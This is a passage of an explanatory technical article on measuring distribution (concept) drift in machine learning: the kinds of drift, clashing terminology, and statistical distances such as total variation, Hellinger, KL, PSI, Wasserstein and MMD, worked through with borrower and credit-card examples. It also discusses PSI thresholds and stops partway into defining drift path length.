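# Measuring distribution drift: its size, speed and form, and its relation to a model's loss

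## What can be measured about a changing data distribution?

Distribution drift, which most of the literature calls concept drift, is a change over time in the probability distribution that generates data. It matters in machine learning because a model usually learns from past data and is then used on later data. Spam filters, credit scores and forecasts of electricity demand all depend on the later data resembling the earlier data. Much of the research on drift is about detecting change and adapting to it. A smaller body of work measures the size and speed of the change and the part of the data in which it happens.

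### Streams, models and errors

A stream is a sequence of data points with time stamps. Most of this work deals with classification, where each point pairs an input X, made up of several attributes, with a label Y to be predicted. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a chemical plant, where X holds the sensor readings at 2 p.m. on 2 January and Y is the true quality of the product at that moment. A model is a function that takes an input and returns a predicted label. A loss function L scores the prediction against the true label. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

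In the survey's account, a stream learner works in a loop. The model predicts a label for the new input. The true label arrives, sometimes after a long delay, and the learner computes the loss. The learner may then use the pair to update the model. Every point therefore serves as a test case before it serves as a training example, and the running average of the losses is the prequential error (from "predictive" and "sequential"). Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, write it, after i points, as

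prequential error(i) = (1/i) · [L(y_1, ŷ_1) + L(y_2, ŷ_2) + … + L(y_i, ŷ_i)],

where y_k is the true label of point k and ŷ_k the model's prediction before it trains on that point. This average is pessimistic, because it keeps counting the mistakes that the model made when it had seen few examples. The three authors therefore prefer an average over the most recent points only, or one in which old errors gradually lose weight. Forgetting has a price, however. They calculate that an average needs at least 18,444 points to lie within one percentage point of its expected value with 95% probability. On a fast-changing stream, a stretch of that length may cover several different distributions.

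### The concept and its parts

The word "concept" comes from an older kind of machine learning, in which it often meant a class of objects and the rule that picks them out. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* (Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva, 2007) illustrates this usage with STAGGER, an artificial dataset of blocks that differ in size, colour and shape. The rule that assigns labels uses these three attributes and changes over time, but at any moment it gives each block exactly one label. In many real tasks, identical inputs can have different labels, as when two patients with the same test results have different illnesses.

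*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) adopts a probabilistic definition of concept drift from the survey by Gama and colleagues. The concept at time t is the joint distribution P_t(X,Y), the probability of every combination of input X and label Y. Drift occurs between times t and u whenever P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y).

Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define drift more narrowly, as change that nobody could foresee. They treat the warming that comes every summer as part of the concept. Gama and colleagues, by contrast, count the return of an earlier concept as a form of drift. The broad definition is more convenient for measurement, because the distance between the January and July distributions is the same whether or not anyone expected the change.

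The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

P(X) describes which inputs occur and how often. P(Y|X) gives the probabilities of the labels for a given input. P(Y) gives the overall frequencies of the labels, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs with a given label look like. Any of these can change. The survey illustrates the main possibilities with someone who is looking for an apartment and wants a program to sort property news into relevant and irrelevant articles. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant, and those about holiday homes are not. If the news site gets a new editor and the writing style changes, P(X) changes while dwelling houses stay relevant. This is covariate drift. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, a larger share of the news is relevant, so P(Y) changes. This is label drift.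 If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, an article that was relevant last month is now irrelevant, so P(Y|X) changes. This is posterior drift.

In practice these kinds of drift are hard to keep apart. The crisis changes P(X) as well as P(Y), because the mix of articles is different. Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change at all unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does. They give a small example with two products, a and b, where the label records whether an item has a defect. The manufacturer improves product a and halves its defect rate. Nothing else happens, yet several other quantities move as a consequence:

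| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of product a among all items | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability that an item of product a has a defect | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability that an item of product b has a defect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of defective items overall | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Share of product a among defective items | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The input distribution is constant here, so the label drift is due entirely to posterior drift. Measuring only the label frequencies would reveal the label drift but not its cause.

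The kinds of drift also differ in the data needed to detect them. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, note that inputs alone are enough to detect a change in P(X), whereas detecting a change in P(Y|X), or posterior drift, typically requires labels. If labels arrive late or never, posterior drift can go unnoticed for a long time.

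### Names that clash

The same term can mean different things in different papers on drift, so figures reported under one name may not be comparable. Webb and colleagues (2015) use "class drift" for a change in P(Y|X), such as when a new tax law changes which attributes mark out a compliant taxpayer. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses "class drift" for a change in P(Y) and "posterior drift" for a change in P(Y|X). The journal version, *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, calls a change in P(Y|X) "conditional class drift" instead.

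The popular terms "real drift" and "virtual drift" are used inconsistently. Real drift usually means a change in P(Y|X) and virtual drift a change in P(X), as in Cerqueira and colleagues and in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* by Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023). But the survey by Gama and colleagues lists several other meanings of virtual drift. Some authors use it for an effect of incomplete data, with no change in the world. Others use it for a change in the data that moves the decision boundary (the line between inputs that get different labels), or for a change that does not affect the target concept. Read and Žliobaitė define real drift as a change in P(X|Y), which is not the same as a change in P(Y|X). For example, when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, P(X|Y) is constant, while P(Y|X), the probability of the disease given the symptoms, goes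 up.

### Detecting, measuring and costing drift

It takes different tools to detect a change in a data distribution, measure its size, describe its form and assess the harm it does. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) treats detecting a shift, finding examples that typify it and judging its harmfulness as separate tasks. Hinder and colleagues likewise distinguish whether and when drift occurs from how severe it is, where in the data it lies and how to explain it to a human operator.

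Hinder and colleagues state the detection problem formally by treating the time at which a point arrives as a random variable T. There is no drift exactly when T and the data are statistically independent, meaning that a point's arrival time gives no information about its content. Similarly, there is no posterior drift exactly when the label is independent of T once the input is known. A detector tests a hypothesis of this sort and returns yes or no, perhaps with a date for the drift.

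On a stream that always drifts, the hypothesis of no change is false, and given enough data, a sensitive test will reject it in every period, whether the change is trivial or drastic. Webb and colleagues made this objection in 2017, writing that detectors are of limited use where drift is continual because "they should always flag drift as present". Their example of what a detector leaves out is the Australian electricity market, with half-hourly records from May 1996 to December 1998. Until 2 May 1997 the price in the state of Victoria was constant, so the New South Wales price produced all the drift in the two prices. Then a trial market opened between the states, and the Victorian price briefly dominated the drift before both contributed. A detector would easily find the jumps, as Webb and colleagues concede in the journal version, but it would not show which price was responsible.

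The same difficulty appears in how researchers test detectors. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real-world datasets. Nobody knows when or how often such data drifted on their own, so the team first shuffled each stream at random to remove as much of the existing drift as possible, then inserted artificial changes at known points. This lets them count hits and false alarms fairly, but it also removes the continual background drift for which a yes-or-no answer is least useful.

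Drift detection often involves measurement. Hinder and colleagues observe that many detectors estimate a rate of change internally and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. These detectors measure drift but discard the measurement. Reporting the amount of drift requires a distance D(t,u) between the data distributions at times t and u. The distance between the start and end of a period is the drift magnitude, and the same distance function can be used to derive the drift's speed and the length of the path between those two points. It can also be applied to single attributes or groups of them. A single instant rarely supplies enough data to estimate a distribution, so analysts estimate each one from a window, which is a stretch of the stream such as a day or a month.

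Cost is a property of a model and a drift together. Take a fixed model f. Its loss change between t and u is

loss change = E_u[L(Y, f(X))] − E_t[L(Y, f(X))],

where E_t and E_u are expected values under the distributions at the two times. The prequential error does not isolate this quantity, because the learner keeps updating the model while the distribution moves. A related quantity is the retraining gain: the loss of the old model on the new distribution minus the loss of the best model of the same class there. It shows how much of the new loss a better-fitted model could avoid.

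The two products from the table show that the size of a drift can be a poor guide to its effect on a model's loss. Suppose the model predicts "no defect" for every item. Its error rate falls from 10% before the improvement to 7.5% afterwards, so the loss change is negative. The retraining gain is zero because "no defect" is still the likelier label for both products. Webb and colleagues report that Kelly and co-authors in 1999 considered posterior drift, the kind in this example, the most important because any model must be updated after it to stay accurate, but this model needs no update. Covariate drift can raise the loss even though every input keeps its label probabilities, if inputs on which the model is weak become more frequent. Hinder and colleagues call the connection between model loss and real drift "rather vague" and heavily dependent on the class of models and the precise set-up.

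### From disagreeing labels to distances between distributions

The early measures of drift came from learning theory and counted disagreements. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, imagined a Rip van Winkle who wakes for one day at a time, and asked how long he can nap before he loses touch with the world. In their model the inputs x always come from the same distribution. A labelling function f_t gives each input the label 0 or 1, and this function may change a little between one example and the next. The limit on its movement is a number Δ such that

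P[f_t(x) ≠ f_{t+1}(x)] ≤ Δ.

In a 2000 paper, Bartlett and colleagues defined the drift rate as the probability that two successive functions disagree on an input drawn from the data. If the functions disagree on inputs that make up 2% of the data, the drift rate is 0.02.

In *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning*, Minku, White and Yao (2010) compared the old concept with the new one once the change was complete. Their class severity is the percentage of the input space whose label has changed. In their example, the input space has four equal parts, one labelled class 1 and three labelled class 0. The class 1 part becomes class 0 and one of the class 0 parts becomes class 1, so two of the four parts change and the severity is 50%. They also proposed a variant that measures only the worst-affected class. In the example, class 1 loses all of its original area and class 0 loses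 a third, so the variant gives 100%.

Severity and drift rate can differ widely because severity ignores how often inputs occur. If only 1% of the data falls in the half of the input space whose labels changed, severity is still 50%, while the drift rate, which is the probability of disagreement, is 0.01. The drift rate is more relevant to how much a drift affects a model's loss.

The main limitation of both measures is that they assume one fixed label per input. In the example of the two products, an item of either kind can be defective or sound, so there is no labelling function to compare. If we replace the probabilities with the more likely label, that label is "no defect" both before and after the change, so both measures are zero even though the defect rate of product a has halved. Webb and colleagues also object to the drift rate of Bartlett and colleagues because, if the input distribution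 changes too, it is unclear which distribution to use to calculate the probability of disagreement.

Parts of the remedy already existed. The 1998 technical report *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* defines the disagreement probability under the current input distribution and separately limits how much that distribution can change. The limit uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, had considered examples and labels drawn from a changing joint distribution and derived a rate of change at which learning remains possible. Both works use the rate as a condition in a theorem, and neither had to estimate it from a stream. Minku and colleagues also defined a concept as a joint distribution and added a "feature severity"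 for changes in the inputs, but they had no measure for changes in label probabilities that do not flip the label.

In 2015, Webb and colleagues replaced the labelling function with a distance between two probability distributions. This distance can be applied to the joint distribution or to P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) or P(X|Y). They deliberately did not prescribe which distance to use, and acknowledged that it was not yet clear what properties a good one should have.

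## How far apart are two distributions?

Hinder and colleagues list nine popular ways to score the difference between two windows of a stream. Their survey includes several statistical distances. These measure different quantities, so which of two drifts is larger can depend on the distance used.

Take a feature with three ordered values: the number of payments, 0, 1 or 2, that a borrower has missed in the past two months. At the start the shares of the three values are P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Consider two possible drifts:

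- A = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The share of borrowers with no missed payments falls by 0.1 and the share with two rises by 0.1.
- B = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The share with one missed payment falls by 0.1 and the share with two rises by 0.1.

Whether A or B is the larger drift depends on the distance.

Some of the distances are metrics. A metric is zero only between identical distributions and is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Webb and colleagues favour total variation and Hellinger distance because both are metrics, and they consider symmetry highly desirable when measuring drift between two periods.

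### Differences in probability

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

TV(P,Q) = ½ · Σ_z |P(z) − Q(z)|,

where z runs over the possible values. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no value in common. For both A and B it is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10% of the probability has moved to a different value. The other 90% is the overlap between the two distributions. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, suggest that banks report this overlap, because people without statistical training can understand it. Total variation also limits how well anyone can tell the two periods apart. Someone who sees a single record, equally likely to come from before or after the drift, can name the right period at most (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55% of the time.

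The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(P,Q) = √(½ · Σ_z (√P(z) − √Q(z))²).

It also runs from 0 to 1. Because of the square roots, a given change counts for more when the probability is small. A rise from 0 to 0.01 adds about 200 times as much to the sum as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. Drifts A and B both add 0.1 to the share of value 2, but A raises it from 0.5 and B from 0.3, so B is the larger drift, at 0.101 compared with 0.089. Some papers, such as *Deficit Estimates for the Logarithmic Sobolev Inequality* (2018), omit the factor ½. The maximum is then √2, and the figure for A would be 0.125.

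### Ratios of probabilities

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_z P(z) · log(P(z) / Q(z)).

*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) describes KL(P‖Q) as the surprise of an observer who expects data from Q and receives data from P. With natural logarithms, KL(P‖A) is 0.030 and KL(P‖B) is 0.041, so B is again the larger drift.

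The KL divergence is not a metric, partly because its value depends on the direction. For example, KL(A‖P) is 0.032, slightly more than KL(P‖A). The difference can be much larger. If a drift C eliminates value 2 and leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0), KL(C‖P) is 0.255, but KL(P‖C) is infinite because P assigns positive probability to a value that is impossible under C. A reported KL divergence therefore means little without its direction.

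The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P,Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M).

M gives positive probability to every value that occurs under P or Q, so the divergence is always finite. Its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69, and its square root is a metric. For drift C, the divergence is 0.082. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) treats the upper limit as a trade-off that keeps the numbers stable in extreme cases but makes the measure less sensitive to shifts.

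Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI), which adds the KL divergences in the two directions:

PSI(P,Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = Σ_z (Q(z) − P(z)) · log(Q(z) / P(z)).

Statisticians also call this sum the Jeffreys divergence. It is symmetric but violates the triangle inequality, and it has no upper limit. Its value is 0.063 for A and 0.081 for B. A small category can dominate the total. If a category grows from 0.1% of the data to 3%, it adds 0.029 · log 30 ≈ 0.099, although the total variation distance may be only 0.029.

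If a category is empty in one period but not in the other, PSI is infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out. Implementations need a workaround, and the choice can change the result a great deal. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that skips categories that are empty in the current data. With this formula, the PSI of drift C is 0.102, which comes entirely from the growth of value 1, even though a fifth of the original population has disappeared.

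### Order and spacing

None of the measures so far depends on the order of the values. They would give the same results if the numbers 0, 1 and 2 were codes for three web browsers. Other distances do depend on order because they use the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability of a value no greater than x.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative functions:

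KS(P,Q) = max_x |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)|.

The cumulative shares are (0.5, 0.8, 1) for P, (0.4, 0.7, 1) for A and (0.5, 0.7, 1) for B. The largest gap from P is 0.1 for both A and B. This distance is a metric and ranges from 0 to 1. It depends on the order of the values but not on their spacing, so it stays the same if an analyst converts incomes from dollars to euros or takes their logarithms. It does not suit categories without an order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of how a customer applied for credit: at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. The distance also responds weakly to changes in the tails of a distribution. If the incomes of the richest 1% triple and all others stay the same, the distance between the old and new distributions cannot exceed 0.01.

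The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For a single numeric feature it equals the area between the cumulative functions:

W(P,Q) = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx.

Drift A moves 0.1 of the probability by two steps, so the distance is 0.2. Drift B moves the same amount by one step, so the distance is 0.1. *Synthetic Data Blueprint (SDB)* (2025) describes how to calculate the distance for two samples of equal size by sorting both, pairing their values in order, and averaging the absolute differences. A variant called Wasserstein-2 squares the distances before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives long moves more weight.

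The Wasserstein distance is a metric with no upper limit. Its value is in the units of the feature, so distances for different features are hard to compare. A distance of 0.2 metres becomes 20 when the same data are in centimetres. *DEA-IDS*, a study of intrusion detection on networks of connected devices, computes Wasserstein and Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances on unscaled features from two datasets. It selects features with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance below 0.1 and treats the Wasserstein values as meaningful only relative to each feature's scale. The Wasserstein distance is also sensitive to outliers. If a faulty sensor adds 1,000 to one reading in a thousand, the Wasserstein distance is 1, while total variation is at most 0.001.

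### Average gaps and similarities

The energy distance also uses the spacing of the values, and it works for features with any number of dimensions. Draw two independent points X and X′ from P, and two more, Y and Y′, from Q. Then

energy distance = 2 · E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where ‖X − Y‖ is the ordinary distance between two points. If P and Q are the same, points from different periods are on average as far apart as points from the same period, and the result is zero. For drift A, the average gap is 0.88 between periods, 0.82 within the old data and 0.90 within the new, which gives 1.76 − 0.82 − 0.90 = 0.04. For drift B the result is 0.02. The square root of the energy distance is a metric. Some forecasters use half of this quantity, as *Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference* (2021) notes.

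Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, use the energy distance to measure "drift degree" in DriftVis, a tool that plots how a stream changes. They chose this distance because the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. They divide it by 2 · E‖X − Y‖, which removes the units and keeps the result between 0 and 1. On this scale A is 0.023 and B is 0.011.

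Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the distance between two points with a similarity score k(x,y), called a kernel:

MMD² = E[k(X,X′)] + E[k(Y,Y′)] − 2 · E[k(X,Y)].

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). It equals 1 when x and y are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. With this kernel MMD is a metric, so it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Some other kernels can give an MMD of zero even when the distributions differ. If k(x,y) = xy, for instance, MMD is the difference between the two means, so it is zero for any drift that leaves the mean unchanged.

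The width σ can change the result as much as the choice of distance does. For the borrowers, a kernel with σ = 0.1 is so narrow that any two different values count as wholly dissimilar, and MMD is 0.141 for both drifts. At σ = 1 it is 0.132 for A and 0.089 for B. At σ = 10 it is 0.020 for A and 0.010 for B, the same two-to-one ratio as the Wasserstein distance. *Magnitude Distance* (2026) also reports that MMD was unstable across kernel widths when the number of dimensions varied. MMD values are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same kernel and width.

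Energy distance is a special case of MMD. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that the two are equivalent when MMD uses a suitable kernel built from the distances between points. *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) shows that, with such a kernel, the squared MMD is exactly half the energy distance.

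Several of these distances share a general form. Pick a family of test functions f, and find the largest difference between their averages under the two distributions:

d(P,Q) = max_f |E_P[f(X)] − E_Q[f(X)]|.

*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) derives three distances in this way. If f can be the indicator of any event (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), the result is total variation. If the events must have the form "X is at most x", it is Kolmogorov-Smirnov. If f can be any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it is Wasserstein. A Wasserstein distance of 0.2 therefore means that the average number of missed payments has changed by at most 0.2. Under drift A, the average rises by exactly 0.2, from 0.7 to 0.9. MMD uses a family of functions that depends on the kernel, and the discrepancy uses the losses of the models in a class.

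### Two drifts, three rankings

The results for the borrowers fall into three groups.

| Distance | P to A | P to B | Larger drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 | equal |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.100 | 0.100 | equal |
| Hellinger | 0.089 | 0.101 | B |
| KL, from old to new | 0.030 | 0.041 | B |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.008 | 0.010 | B |
| PSI | 0.063 | 0.081 | B |
| Wasserstein | 0.200 | 0.100 | A |
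| Energy distance | 0.040 | 0.020 | A |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.132 | 0.089 | A |

Which drift is larger depends on the distance used, and that choice should follow from what the values mean. If two missed payments are much worse than one, it is reasonable to count A as larger. If the values are arbitrary codes, the Wasserstein result depends on how they happen to be numbered. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 changes the Wasserstein distance to 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, but leaves total variation, Hellinger, KL, Jensen-Shannon and PSI the same.

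Still, the distances are not independent of each other. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* collects the inequalities that connect them. Among them are

H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 · H, TV ≤ √(KL/2), and W ≤ TV · (the largest gap between two values).

The Hellinger distance shrinks to zero exactly when total variation does. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, but the converse is false. If one record in a million takes a value that never occurred before, total variation is 0.000001 and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is infinite. On the scale of missed payments, where the largest gap between values is 2, a total variation distance of 0.1 allows a Wasserstein distance of up to 0.2, and drift A reaches this limit.

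The properties that matter most in choosing a distance are these:

| Distance | Range | Metric? | Depends on order or spacing? | Needs bins or a density estimate for numeric data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | yes | no | yes |
| KL | 0 to infinity | no | no | yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to log 2 | its square root is | no | yes |
| PSI | 0 to infinity | no | no | yes, normally bins |
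| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0 to 1 | yes | order only | no |
| Wasserstein | 0 to infinity | yes | spacing | no |
| Energy distance | 0 to infinity | its square root is | spacing | no |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0 to √2 | yes | spacing, through the kernel | no |

KL and PSI are infinite whenever a value is possible in one period and impossible in the other, which is common in practice. The Wasserstein and energy distances grow without limit as the distributions move further apart, but they are finite whenever both distributions have a finite mean.

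### Texts and images

Analysts first have to turn a text or an image into something that these distances can compare, because it is not a single number or category. For texts, the simplest approach is to count words and compare their frequencies in two periods. Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, survey measures for comparing texts from different domains, such as newswire and Twitter, and cite work that treats two periods as two domains. They find that word frequencies take little computation to compare, but most words are rare, so the distributions are sparse. Many researchers therefore use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes for each item. Similar items have similar lists.

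Energy distance and MMD can be computed directly on embeddings. One can also train a classifier to distinguish old items from new ones and convert its error into a distance, as in the proxy A-distance. The closer the classifier is to random guessing, the smaller the distance.

The Fréchet distance summarises each set of embeddings by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. It is

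d² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both sets follow a normal distribution, d is exactly the Wasserstein-2 distance between them. For images, the usual version is the Fréchet inception distance, which takes its embeddings from an image classifier called Inception and reports d². *Improving atomic force microscopy structure discovery via style-translation* (2025) lists it next to Wasserstein, energy distance and MMD for work on microscope images.

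Real embeddings rarely follow a normal distribution, and the Fréchet distance misses any change that preserves the mean and covariance. In one dimension, the formula reduces to d² = (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a coordinate first follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and later takes only the values −1 and 1, each half of the time. The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, so the distance is zero even though the distribution has a very different shape.

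MAUVE is a score that researchers developed to compare machine-written text with human writing, and that a study of drift in user prompts later adopted. It works in four steps:

1. A language model computes an embedding for every text from both sets.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts all the embeddings into groups, and the share of each set in each group gives two histograms, P and Q.
3. For each mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1, the method computes KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R). Both are finite, because R covers every group that occurs in P or Q.
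4. It converts each divergence to exp(−c · KL), where c is a fixed constant, plots the resulting pairs as a curve and takes the area under it.

MAUVE measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the histograms are identical, so a larger drift gives a lower score. The clusters serve as bins, and once the histograms are built, the distance between clusters doesn't affect the score.

All of these measures depend on the network that produces the embeddings. If the network gives the same embedding to two texts that differ in a way that matters, no distance between embeddings can detect a shift from one to the other. MAUVE scores computed with different networks are not comparable, and neither are Fréchet distances.

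### Choosing a distance for numeric data

With a continuous feature such as income, nearly every value may occur only once. Total variation and the other measures that compare probabilities value by value then need an estimate of the distribution, usually made by sorting the values into bins. In 2017, Webb and colleagues used five bins per attribute, with boundaries set so that each bin held the same number of records from the whole stream.

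Binning can hide drift. If an analyst puts one and two missed payments into a single bin, P becomes (0.5, 0.5), A becomes (0.4, 0.6) and B becomes (0.5, 0.5), so drift B is no longer visible. If the analyst instead merges zero and one, A and B both become (0.7, 0.3) and can't be told apart. Merging values never increases total variation, Hellinger, KL, Jensen-Shannon or PSI, so coarser bins either make drift look smaller or leave its measured size unchanged.

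Goldenberg and Webb's 2019 survey of distances for measuring drift in numeric data recommends the Hellinger distance for one feature or a few, largely for computational reasons, according to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025). For a single feature, Hellinger, KL, total variation and Kolmogorov-Smirnov are all feasible on samples of any size. With many features, the first three require estimating a joint distribution whose complexity grows exponentially with the number of features, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov does not extend beyond two features. Wasserstein and MMD can handle many features but take too long on large samples.

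*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), another survey, also describes the Hellinger distance as best suited to data with few dimensions, since histograms become sparse and unstable in many. The Wasserstein distance takes less computation for a single feature, where sorting the two samples is enough. With several features, the general method takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, so doubling the sample multiplies the time by about eight. Tan and colleagues at American Express reduce this time by splitting the data into batches and measuring the distance batch by batch. Splitting 5,000 points into 100 batches of 50 cuts the cubic part of the computation by a factor of 10,000.

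Hellinger has a further convenience: an exact formula when both distributions are normal. Goldenberg and Webb (2020), in *PCA-based drift and shift quantification framework for multidimensional data*, use it to create test data with a known amount of drift. For one feature whose mean moves by Δ while its standard deviation σ stays the same, the formula reduces to

H² = 1 − exp(−(Δ/σ)² / 8).

A move of one standard deviation gives a Hellinger distance of 0.34, a move of five gives 0.98 and a move of ten gives almost 1. The Wasserstein distances for the same moves are σ, 5σ and 10σ. Hellinger distance is therefore informative about small and medium drifts but hardly distinguishes large drifts from very large ones. For this reason, NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, the guide to a monitoring tool, recommends Hellinger distance for medium shifts. It lists a similar weakness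 for Jensen-Shannon.

The recommendation also leaves a gap for models that use dozens of numeric features, as many do. Goldenberg and Webb (2020) themselves describe a "paucity of methods" for measuring drift in multidimensional numeric data.

### Where the PSI thresholds come from

Most of these distances have no convention for what counts as large, but PSI does. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change that deserves a closer look, and one above 0.25 means a large change that may require a new model.

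Potgieter and colleagues trace the rule to Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring, which is also the earliest source they know for PSI and its name. Lewis introduced the two thresholds in an example and, according to Potgieter and colleagues, did not tie them to a defined size of shift or to sampling error. Textbooks then repeated the thresholds, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), for instance, takes them from a 2006 book by Siddiqi. The rule has since spread beyond banking, with some variation. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

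Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people use the thresholds without considering the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Yurdakul and Naranjo later showed that, when the distribution has not changed, a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution in large samples. The right threshold for a statistical test therefore depends on the number of records and the number of categories.

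Potgieter and colleagues measured the consequences by simulation. They took a reference population spread equally over 5 or 10 categories and drew a million samples for each setting, either from that population or from one whose true PSI was 0.1. The table gives the share of samples with a PSI of at least 0.25, the rule's threshold for building a new model.

| Sample size | No change, 5 categories | No change, 10 categories | True PSI 0.1, 5 categories | True PSI 0.1, 10 categories |
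|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The false alarms in small samples are a serious defect. With 50 borrowers in 10 categories, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18, already in the range that warrants a closer look, and some banks have portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. Potgieter and colleagues also criticize the rule because, in the last row, it hardly ever triggers a new model after a moderate shift. This criticism is less convincing because the true PSI is 0.1 in these samples, so a result below 0.25 is correct. Whether a shift of that size should trigger a new model depends on the model, whatever the sample size.

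A given PSI also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of change. For a feature with two equally common values, PSI reaches 0.1 when the split moves from 50–50 to about 66–34. If one value starts at 1% of the data, PSI reaches 0.1 when that value rises to about 6%. Drifts A and B both count as no substantial change under the rule, though a tenth of the probability has moved.

Significance tests are not an obvious improvement, because in a large sample they can detect shifts that few people would rebuild a model over. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider 100,000 customers whose split between men and women moves from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although the PSI is only 0.0001.

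Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any category's share has changed by more than a tolerance δ. This separates the size of a shift from the evidence for it, if a bank sets δ by how much change would make its model unreliable. But their recommended δ is a multiple of the standard error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. In their examples from a South African bank, it is about 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in 5 categories and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories. A shift of one percentage point in every category would be within the tolerance for the small portfolio and more than six times the tolerance for the large one, even if it harmed both models equally.

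## How fast does a distribution move, and along what path?

The distance between the distributions at two dates doesn't show how the distribution changed in between. A shop's sales data can look the same in two successive Januaries even though they changed every month in between. In 2015, Webb and colleagues therefore used the distance D(t,u) to define further measures of how long a distribution moved, how fast it moved, and the total length of its path.

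One of their examples is the introduction of credit cards with radio chips, which changed the kinds of fraud that criminals could commit. Suppose each payment record shows whether the card has a chip. The share of payments with a chip card is 0.1 for a long time, rises by 0.008 a week for 100 weeks and then stays at 0.9. The distribution of this yes-or-no variable depends only on that share, so the measures are easy to calculate.

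### Magnitude, path length and rate

With total variation as the distance, the chip drift has a magnitude D(t,u) of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its duration, u − t, is 100 weeks.

The path length adds up the distances that the distribution covers in small steps. Webb and colleagues divide the period into n equal steps and let n grow without limit:

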